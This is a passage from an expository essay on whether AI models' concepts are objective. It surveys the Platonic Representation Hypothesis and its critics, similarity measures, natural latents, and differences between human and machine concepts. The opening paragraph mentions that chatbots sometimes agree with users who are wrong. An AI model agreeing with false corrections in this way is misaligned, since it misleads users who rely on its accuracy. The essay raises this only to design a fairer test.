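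Correcting a model may help show whether it has made a mistake or has a different concept. Someone could tell the picture-book model that puffins belong to the auk family and see whether it stops calling them penguins. If it does, that is some evidence that it was using the biological category and had misapplied it. But chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong, so the test should include false corrections, such as the claim that emperor penguins aren't penguins. A model that accepts both corrections may only be agreeing with the user.

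## Whether models agree, and whether agreement shows that concepts are objective

If systems trained on different corpora ended up with the same concepts anyway, the argument from differing data would fail at its first step. A defender of objectivity could then argue in the opposite direction:

1. Capable models trained on different data come to represent things alike.
2. The best explanation is that they all track the same world.
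3. So their concepts are not arbitrary.

Researchers have found real agreement between models, but they dispute how far it goes and what causes it.

### Measuring agreement

The best-known version of this idea comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained for different tasks on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of people in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the training data are the shadows.

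Researchers can't compare two models' embeddings number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and their entries needn't correspond. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each item *i*, they find the *k* nearest items in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and count how many appear in both sets. The score is the average over all *n* items:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

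Suppose an image model and a language model each place five objects on a line. The image model puts a cup at 0, a mug at 1, a bowl at 3, a plate at 7 and a tray at 8. The language model was trained on a lot of text about tea trays, and it puts the cup at 0, the mug at 2, the tray at 3, the bowl at 7 and the plate at 8. The table gives the two nearest neighbours of each object.

| Object | Image model | Language model | Shared |
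|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | mug, bowl | mug, tray | 1 |
| Mug | cup, bowl | tray, cup | 1 |
| Bowl | mug, cup | plate, tray | 0 |
| Plate | tray, bowl | bowl, tray | 2 |
| Tray | plate, bowl | mug, cup | 0 |

The models share four neighbours out of ten, so the overlap is 0.4. Two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each object has only four possible neighbours and each model picks two of them. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

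Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. This is still above chance, since a single comparison in the usual test, with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours each, would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

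Another test, called stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained link. If the combined network still works, the two have compatible representations at that point. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study that stitched together networks trained on two image collections, ImageNet and Places-365. The combined network performed well, which suggests the choice of pictures mattered less than one might expect. But the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, and early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges, not to categories such as cups.

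### Correcting for chance

Neighbour overlap uses only the nearest few items, while centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, uses every pair. Each model produces a table of how similar each pair of items is, and CKA measures how well the two tables match after adjusting for their averages. A score of 1 means one adjusted table is a scaled copy of the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher agreement scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is the length of their embeddings. When each item is represented by a very long list of random numbers, every item is about equally unlike every other, so two unrelated similarity tables look much the same. This inflates CKA a lot but has little effect on neighbour overlap. The other reason is that researchers often compare every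 layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score by luck is more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects.

1. They calculated the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole calculation, and did this many times.
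3. They took as a threshold τ a score that the shuffled data exceeded no more than about 5% of the time.
4. They set scores at or below the threshold to zero and converted a higher score *s* to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), so that perfect agreement still scores 1.

They then tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language model's ability, before and after the correction.

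| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | similarities between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall arrangement, after fitting one model to the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | each item's ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

There was still evidence that better models agree more about neighbours, but most of the evidence that they agree more about the overall arrangement disappeared. Gröger and colleagues also found that models agree about which items are close together but not about how close they are. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, on which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, since models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours.

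### The replies of September and October 2026

In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they compared minimum spanning trees, which gives a global measure that ignores exact distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items. In the example, the image model's tree links cup to mug, mug to bowl, bowl to plate and plate to tray. The language model's tree links cup to mug, mug to tray, tray to bowl and bowl to plate. The trees share two of their four links.

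On the same 204 pairs, agreement between trees was above chance in every case, even after the correction. It was also strongly correlated with neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that models converge globally as well as locally on which items are related.

They then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed about its length,

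weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are the rescaled distances in the two models and τ now sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%. Some decline is inevitable with a stricter measure. The more important finding is that the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded.

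In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) challenged both conclusions. A spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the models' trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of local agreement. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but the paper didn't establish that they increase with model size.

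They criticize the correction that Gröger and colleagues use. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.30 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 and 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17, so the larger model appears to agree less with the vision model after the correction. This could be the right result if the higher threshold reflects how easily the larger model's best layer matches by chance. But when researchers search all the layers, the layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best.

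In LLaMA-1, a family of Meta models, the correction changed a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, from either the middle or the end of the models, the trend kept its direction. They argue that the loss of the trend doesn't disprove global convergence, but they don't claim that their own result proves it.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapses when researchers use far more pictures but still count only a few neighbours, and concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the test has become stricter, because ten neighbours are the closest 1% of about a thousand pictures but only the closest 0.001% of a million. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable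 in most of the settings they describe.

Even if that explains the whole collapse, the collapse should concern anyone who thinks concept boundaries are objective. Models could all place cups near bowls and far from penguins but still differ on which cups are most like bowls, and borderline cases depend on these finer comparisons.

### From agreement to a single world

Models' agreement about which items are neighbours is well enough established to need an explanation. Huh and colleagues suggest three factors that contribute to it. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to general-purpose models. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

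The preference for simplicity is an inductive bias, so it could make networks agree whatever the world is like. Huh and colleagues suggest that it also leads towards the truth, because scientists have found that the basic laws of nature are fairly simple. But the simplicity of those laws gives little reason to expect a simple boundary between cups and bowls.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world. The world is a sequence of events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way, with exactly one observation for each event. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it gives two observations *a* and *b* approaches their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

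PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

For example, if cups appear in 10% of scenes, saucers in 5% and both together in 4%, they occur together 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 8 times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If every picture and every word corresponded to exactly one event, pictures and words would have the same PMI values, and models trained on either would learn the same similarities.

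A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a picture can't show what somebody means by freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They suggest that the amount of information two sources share will limit agreement, and they found that more detailed captions improved agreement between language and vision models.

The proof also assumes that all the idealised learners sample the same world with the same probabilities, and this assumption matters more for the argument from differing data. A canteen supplier's catalogue may show plenty of cups and almost no saucers, so a model trained on it would learn a different PMI for the pair. The proof shows that different ways of recording the same events lead to the same similarities, but the sceptic's two corpora record different events.

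### Other explanations for agreement

Models might agree because many language models learn from much the same web pages. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their results fit a statistical rule in which noise shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common has a tenth of the noise. This supports the view that models are estimating the same thing, but that thing could be a fact about the world or about how people write.

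Pictures and text are different data, so comparing vision models with language models avoids the most direct kind of overlap. But some vision models have also learned from text. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions, agree more with language models than other vision models do. They also found that this agreement falls after CLIP models are trained further to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. Text therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but not all of it. A study by You and colleagues also found agreement above chance for vision models that had learned without captions.

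Even if two corpora have no files in common, people made both of them. People choose what to photograph, usually put it near the middle of the picture, and write about what they find worth mentioning. Models trained on such corpora could agree because they have learned what interests people.

Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in a collection of small photographs, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, the map of colour similarity used in the studies of colour naming. The agreement between such different sources is impressive, but CIELAB maps how colours look to people, and camera makers design cameras to capture what people see. Bees can see ultraviolet, so a system trained on data made for bees might arrange colours differently without being wrong.

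Even when people write the training data, a model can learn real differences that they noticed, such as those between penguins and puffins. For a word like "cup", a defender of objectivity could welcome this explanation of the models' agreement, because the community's usage sets the standard. The difficulty comes when communities differ. If most of the text on the web came from people who call the vessel at 1.7 a bowl, most models might call it a bowl too. Their agreement would show that this custom was more common, but not that it was better.

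Finally, the models may be alike because their designers built and trained them in similar ways. Bangachev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models with similar training objectives agree more. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers favour designs that suit the available computer chips and often want systems to imitate human reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that untrained networks with random starting values were more similar to one another than trained networks were. It therefore attributes a substantial part of the similarity to the models' common design.

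That result is a stronger objection to comparisons among language models than to comparisons between language models and vision models. Two untrained networks of similar design can respond alike to a sentence because both receive the same input, but untrained networks have no obvious way to match a photograph of a harbour with a caption about one.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested how training aims and design affect systems that learn to predict what will happen next in simple simulated environments. Each system had a fixed, ready-made vision network and a predictor that learned from that network's output. The predictors all had the same design and task. The vision networks were several versions of DINOv2, two other transformers, and an older convolutional network called ResNet. Li and colleagues measured how closely each predictor's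 neighbours matched those of one DINOv2 system.

During training, the systems based on the other two transformers moved closer to the DINOv2 system in most environments. Similarity inherited from the vision networks doesn't fully explain this, because agreement usually fell when the predictors first processed the visual input, then often rose again as they learned. Training for the same goal can therefore make different systems more similar, but the ResNet system stayed far from the others.

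Poor performance does not seem to fully explain why the ResNet system was the least similar to the reference, a DINOv2 system. The ResNet system did do worse in some environments, succeeding in 26% of attempts at pushing an object into place, compared with 90% for the reference. But in a maze it succeeded in 76% of attempts, slightly more than the three larger DINOv2 systems at 72% to 74%, which were the most similar to the reference. So systems that do about equally well in one world can represent it differently, and similar design seems to explain some of the agreement.

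These explanations can all be partly true, and all are compatible with the influence of a common world. Researchers could separate them by training several model designs on data from communities that have had little contact, with several random starts for each combination. High agreement across communities, even between very different designs, would be much better evidence for the second step of the argument than agreement among models that share both data and design.

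### What the models represent

Landau and Keren argue that even if researchers ruled out all the other explanations, agreement wouldn't show what the models represent. They rely on what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which also arose for the model that took a bin bag for a penguin. If an internal state becomes active whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, the state correlates best with "dog, or horse in poor light". If that is what the state represents, the system made no mistake when it responded to the horse.

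A second model with the same tendency to place horses in poor light among the dogs would have the highest possible neighbour overlap with the first. That agreement would show that the two models respond alike, but a defender of objectivity also needs to know whether either was wrong about the horse, and the overlap doesn't show that.

Landau and Keren think the results of Gröger and colleagues show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, because larger models have more opportunities for accidental correlations. But chance agreement is a different problem, and a statistical correction can remove it. The disjunction problem would remain even if the models agreed perfectly and chance could not explain the agreement.

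One solution, from Millikan, is that a state represents what it has the function of tracking. In older versions of this theory, functions come from evolution. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a difficulty for these versions by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so its thoughts would be about nothing according to these versions. Language models have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren prefer Shea's account, in which a system can also acquire functions through learning and feedback. On that account, the copy's states would come to represent things as it interacted with its surroundings.

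Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what a model's internal states do for it. If a state helps a veterinary chatbot recommend the right dose for a dog, and the chatbot gives bad advice when a dimly lit horse activates the same state, that is a reason to say the state represents dogs. This evidence comes from the chatbot's success and failure at its task, and its similarity to other models adds nothing to it. Without such evidence, they say, the findings support only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

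*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models arrange things in similar ways, even across different kinds of data, but objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models are converging on. Their formal argument refers to the probabilities of events in the world. The paper argues that representations can't be converging on a probability distribution, because a distribution isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that models converge on a representation of those probabilities. But many representations could encode the same probabilities, so Huh and colleagues would still have to explain why models would all learn the same one.

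### Natural latents

A defender of objective boundaries needs a reason to expect different learners to form the same categories, not just to agree on similarities. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, is that the world makes some concepts useful to a wide range of minds, so very different learners tend to arrive at them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result in *Natural Latents* that supports part of this hypothesis.

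They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make observations and explain them with latents. A latent in this sense is an unobserved quantity in an agent's model of the world, and not an entry in a sparse autoencoder. For example, suppose a bakery fills each bag entirely with rye rolls or entirely with wheat rolls, and the weights of the rolls vary at random. Alice and Bob each look at one roll from the top of a bag and one from the bottom. Alice's latent is whether the bag is rye or wheat. It counts as natural because it satisfies two conditions:

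- Mediation: once Alice knows the latent, the top roll tells her nothing more about the bottom one. If the bag is rye, the weight of one roll is no guide to the weight of the other.
- Redundancy: each observation reveals the latent by itself. Either roll is enough to show that the bag is rye.

Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as a more scientific example. If a gas has settled at one temperature, measuring any reasonably large part of it reveals the temperature of the rest. Once we know the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one part gives us almost no more information about their motion in a distant part.

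Suppose that Bob's latent satisfies mediation but may not satisfy redundancy, and that he and Alice make the same predictions about the rolls. The theorem implies that Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers. For example, Bob might have separate categories for wheat, rye from a northern farm and rye from a southern farm, even though the farm makes no difference to the rolls. Both of his rye categories translate into Alice's "rye".

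Bob's latent must contain everything the two rolls have in common, or it wouldn't satisfy mediation. Each roll reveals that the bag is rye, so his latent must contain that fact. If his latent also satisfies redundancy, the same reasoning works in both directions, and their concepts are the same except for the labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latent gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose her latent were "rye, with a top roll that weighs 62 grams". This satisfies mediation, but Bob might use only "rye" and "wheat", which don't determine the weight. More generally, Bob could use the top roll or the bottom roll as his latent. Alice's latent can be a function of his in both cases only if it can be worked out from either roll alone.

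Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents, though the theorem doesn't show that they will. A natural latent contains the least information needed to explain how the observations are related, which suits a system with limited capacity. It also contains the most information that every observation reveals, which suits a system that can't rely on any single observation.

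This is a more promising basis for objective boundaries than neighbour overlap, because it concerns the categories themselves. If "rye bag" is a natural latent for two agents, they will sort every bag in the same way. But the theorem requires the agents to make the same predictions, and agents that learn from different corpora may not. If Bob had learned from a bakery that also sells mixed bags, a rye roll at the top would leave him unsure about the roll at the bottom, whereas Alice would be certain. The theorem wouldn't apply to them. "Rye bag" also wouldn't be a natural latent for Bob, because he couldn't tell from one roll whether the whole bag is rye.

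The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about the observations that their latents explain, so they could make different predictions about croissants. It also tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy. But the cup and bowl classifiers were trained on corpora that differ about cups and bowls themselves. If the corpora contain different vessels, systems trained on them will make different predictions about how wide cups are. If the vessels are the same but the annotators have different customs, the systems could agree about the vessels but make different predictions about what people will call them.

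"Cup" may not be a natural latent for either system anyway. If one observation is a vessel's shape and the other is what people do with it, "cup" fails mediation because knowing that the vessel is a cup doesn't make the two observations independent. People are more likely to drink soup from a wide cup than from a narrow one. "Cup" also fails redundancy, because people drink soup from both cups and bowls, so seeing somebody drink soup doesn't reveal which kind of vessel they are using.

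Even when a latent is approximately natural, the guarantee can be weakest near a boundary. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether it mostly came up heads or mostly tails, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely, someone who sees only the second set of flips has an average of just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. But nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, and for those coins it is roughly a full bit, so an agent can do little better than guess.

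### Similar representations with different boundaries

Two classifiers can draw different boundaries even when their similarities are the same, as the cup and bowl classifiers do. The two would get a perfect score on every measure of agreement described above, because none of those measures uses the labels that put one boundary at 1.5 and the other at 1.9.

Models can also share a boundary but differ in which objects they treat as similar. Suppose two models both separate cups from bowls at a ratio of 1.5, but one gives a lot of weight to a vessel's colour and the other to its material. A white china cup might be closest to a white plastic bowl in the first model and to a blue china bowl in the second. The models' neighbour overlap could be low even though they label every vessel the same way.

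Real models may differ in ways that lead to different boundaries while leaving most neighbours unchanged. Shi and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which two systems learn the same relationships with different training objectives. One learns a squared distance D between two items, and the other learns

g(D) = 2 · (1 − exp(−D / 2t)),

where *t* is a setting of the training method. At t = 1, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so the systems agree completely about neighbours. But suppose that each system accepts an item as a cup if its squared distance from a typical cup is no more than 1.5. The first system accepts only the nearest of the three items, and the second accepts two.

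Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation of why neighbours can match when distances don't. They suggest that models represent the same attributes of an object but weight them differently, partly because of their training data. Two models might both represent a soup cup as a wide vessel with a handle, but one might give more weight to the width and the other to the handle. As in the example of ball-throwing and competitive games, a change in weights alone can move an item across a boundary.

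Agreement about similarity does narrow the options. If two models both place penguins in one tight cluster and puffins in another, with nothing in between, any sensible boundary will fall in the gap. The models may put it in different places, but they will still classify every actual bird the same way. Kuhn thought people need this empty space to learn concepts without definitions. Cups and bowls have no such gap, because potters can make vessels of any width, and some make wide soup cups with a ratio of about 1.7.

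## How machine concepts differ from human ones

Models can learn the same concept boundaries as one another and still differ from people. When a capable model draws a boundary where no person would, at least one of the two boundaries must depend partly on the learner. But we can't tell from the difference which boundary is wrong, if either is. The model may have made a mistake, or it may be responding to something real that people miss.

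### Concepts learned from text alone

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of similarity between human concepts and those of language models, even though the models can learn about lemons and cheetahs without ever seeing or tasting anything. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and must supply the word. After 24 solved examples, Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the expected word for 89% of the descriptions. The researchers treated the internal state that the model formed from each description as its representation of the concept, and compared these states with human judgements.

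Some of the matches were close. A program that put each object in the category with the nearest average state matched human labels 91% of the time, compared with 78% for an older set of word embeddings. The states also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as how fast different animals are, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales.

The model did less well at picking the odd one out of three objects. Its states predicted people's choices 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the researchers estimated that no method could exceed about 68%, because people don't always agree. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with research on people blind from birth, who learn about such properties mainly by inference and whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from sighted people's. This difference may therefore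 come from what is missing in text rather than from a different way of forming concepts.

The 91% figure is weak evidence about boundaries, because the categories were as broad as "animals" and "food", and few objects are borderline cases between those two. Xu and colleagues also warn that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text.

### Similarities that shift with the task

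If a model treats a snake and a lizard as close in one task and distant in another, it is hard to say what its concept of a snake is. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this happens, using the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

They used three tasks to measure how similar people found these things. Belgian students listed features in Dutch, and raters checked which features applied to which items. Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Other Americans rated the similarity of pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The table shows how well the distances between items in one task predicted those in another, measured as the share of variation explained.

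| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | less than half |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | less than half |

The similarities between concepts measured in people stayed largely consistent across tasks, even though the tasks were done in different languages and countries. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people rely on a common core of conceptual knowledge in every task, whereas a language model computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text and may have no such core.

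GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale, just as a person could understand snakes perfectly well but give every pair a 4. Only its ratings were far out of line. Its features and choices agreed with each other as well as people's choices and ratings did, and its features explained 89% of the variation in people's features.

The result is also old by the standards of the field. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B's similarities stabilized as it received more examples. The similarities it formed after one example correlated at 0.80 with those it formed after 120, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. This is evidence of a stable structure, but all these comparisons used the reverse dictionary task. Repeating the three older tasks with a current model, giving it several solved examples of each, would be a fairer test of whether its concepts depend on the question.

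### Typical members and economical categories

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) examined whether language models make similar distinctions. It analysed more than 40 models' embeddings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments of the 1970s, including Rosch's.

To test whether the models' categories match human ones, the study used *k*-means to sort each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. It scored the match from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average score, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat some models a hundred times its size.

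One test of typicality measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". This closeness correlated only weakly with people's typicality ratings, below 0.2 for most models. The layers that separated categories best tended to match those ratings less well than the input embeddings did.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture human category boundaries but miss the finer structure inside them. The claim about boundaries needs some caution, because an agreement score of 0.55 leaves plenty of disagreement and doesn't show whether it concerns borderline items or obvious ones. For input embeddings, even the degree of agreement is uncertain, because the text reports an average of about 0.45 but the results for individual models are all below 0.3.

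The weak result for typicality has held up in one later test. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the comparison using sparse autoencoders, counting two words as similar if they activated many of the same latents. In their main test, on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only 270 million parameters, this measure had almost no correlation with human typicality in most categories.

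But the distance between two words may be a poor measure of what a model has learned about typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested pairs of members from Italian categories by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". Models were better at picking the more typical member when people saw a larger difference between the two, so they do have some information about typicality. For the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, accuracy was almost 20% higher for pairs with large differences than for pairs with small ones.

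Shani and colleagues also argue that models sacrifice detail for economy. They scored each way of grouping items by

L = I(X;C) + β · D,

where I(X;C) is how much an item's cluster reveals about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and β is 1 in the main analysis. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. The researchers suggest that people accept less compact categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

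However, the comparison favours the models because it measures D in each model's own embeddings. A model might place a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 5 and a herring at 6, perhaps because penguins and herrings both appear in texts about cold seas. People might place the same animals at 0, 1, 2 and 6.

| Grouping | L on the model's distances | L on people's distances |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and herring | 1.25 | 3.13 |
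| Robin, sparrow and penguin; herring | 4.31 | 1.31 |

Each grouping scores best on the distances it came from. Because *k*-means looks for clusters with a low D, the comparison favours its clusters over human categories. The studies of colour words used a map of how colours look to people, and they found that human categories were close to the best possible.

A model can also be economical in a different sense, by compressing its training data efficiently. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models approach an optimal compression of that data for predicting the text that comes next. That may well be true, but a compression that works well for predicting text isn't necessarily good for classifying things such as birds.

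### Patterns that people don't use

Changes that people can't see can alter how an image classifier labels a picture. For example, someone who knows how a classifier works can add faint noise to a picture of a panda so that the classifier labels it a gibbon. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

Changes too small to see can have this effect because they add up. A simple classifier might compute its score for "gibbon" as a weighted sum of the brightness of 100,000 pixels, where brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Brightening the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and darkening the others by the same amount would raise the score by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10.

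Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers fooled by adversarial examples were responding to patterns that are "highly predictive, yet brittle". Many researchers had taken such examples to be errors that better training would remove.

1. They altered pictures of dogs imperceptibly until a trained network classified them as cats.
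2. They labelled the altered pictures "cat", so that to a person every label looked wrong.
3. They trained a new network on pictures mislabelled in this way.
4. They tested it on ordinary photographs, where it did much better than chance at recognising real cats.

The visible content of the training pictures couldn't have taught the new network what cats look like. The imperceptible changes must have carried some information about real cats, so they weren't just noise that confused the first network. This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another with a different design, since both networks have learned the same patterns.

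People may be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), also by Buckner, describes an experiment in which people had to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images, though they wouldn't have chosen those labels themselves.

Classifiers also ignore some differences that matter to people. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied this with "model metamers", artificial images or sounds that produce nearly the same activations as a natural one in a chosen layer of a network. The word comes from research on colour vision. A pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green can look identical to people because the human eye has only three kinds of colour receptor.

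When the researchers generated images to match activations in a network's late layers, people often couldn't recognise them. An image that matched the network's activations for a photograph of a dog might look like coloured static. Changes to the networks' training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Other networks often failed to recognise these matched images, called metamers, which suggests that each network has some invariances of its own. Those invariances could well be accidents of the particular network.

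Something similar may happen with words. Calling a shovel yellow doesn't make it any less of a shovel. Bolik and colleagues added as many as five adjectives to the names of objects and checked which of the noun's original latents stayed active. The changes in the latents didn't correspond well to people's judgments of how much the concept had changed. This mismatch may come from the autoencoders, though, since their latents can be unstable.

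### Human and non-human concepts

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) uses results like these to question the common view that neural networks must have developed human concepts because they can now do tasks that people do with those concepts. Freiesleben thinks networks have probably learned some human concepts and some that no human uses. A concept counts as human in this sense if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

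A network that has to tell sweaters from shoes, for example, could rely on several kinds of feature:

- the shape that defines each class
- clues that people also use, such as shoelaces
- clues that people don't use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters
- accidents of the dataset, such as the background of the photographs

Freiesleben argues that networks can't rely only on accidents of the dataset, because developers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task and get excellent results with little extra data. Features that existed only in the original dataset wouldn't help with the new task.

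Some of the evidence that networks use human concepts comes from a method called TCAV. Researchers collect pictures that show a concept, such as red, and pictures that don't. They find the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two groups, then check whether moving a picture's activations in that direction changes the classification. One study using this method found that a network used red to classify fire engines. But the direction may represent something other than the intended concept. For example, if the basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures, the "basketball" direction may represent the color orange.

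TCAV also needs examples of the concept, so researchers can use it only to look for concepts they already have. If a network had learned ten human concepts and a thousand others, TCAV could find only the ten. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

He has a further test for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part should be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part should affect how the network uses the concept. Many studies check only the first condition. This test would be even harder to apply to a non-human concept, because researchers would first have to work out what the concept applies to.

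### Categories without a word

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) argues that an AI system's output could express a category for which people have no word or description. In its example, people in a community have started to die younger. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather reports, crime statistics and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease, but it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that no phrase in our language, however long, picks out the same things.

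Some philosophers would say that an AI system can't have concepts that match none of ours, because we could always translate its output if it meant anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its groupings. Standard methods of interpreting an unfamiliar speaker also rely on the speaker's beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have.

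Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with such a category. We can find the closest category of our own and accept that it doesn't match exactly, or we can adopt the system's category by introducing a new word, such as "gloobish". If "gloobish" just means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", we have learned very little. Cappelen and Dever would prefer the word to refer to the property itself, much as "arthritis", when a patient says it, can refer to the disease that doctors have identified. But they aren't sure that people can defer to an AI system as patients defer to doctors.

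They also accept that not just anything can have a meaning. In one of their examples, someone claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, and that the position of its quartz crystals gives it this meaning. Nobody should believe this without an explanation of how crystals could do that, and the same is true of a claim that a flashing red light means something.

To address objectivity, the account should also explain when the light is wrong. In the example of the early deaths, the system's job is to find what shortens lives, so if it labels a second flock "gloobish" and nothing about that flock is connected with early deaths, it has probably made a mistake. People could discover the mistake even if they couldn't define "gloobish".

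### Human categories in the training data

Much of the evidence that machine concepts resemble human ones may reflect how people labelled the training data. Mueller argues that resemblances between image classifiers and people are as likely as not "smuggled in through human-designed training sets". People chose the labels, so a classifier that learned them will have human-like categories whatever its design. Its developers could instead have trained it on categories that no person would use.

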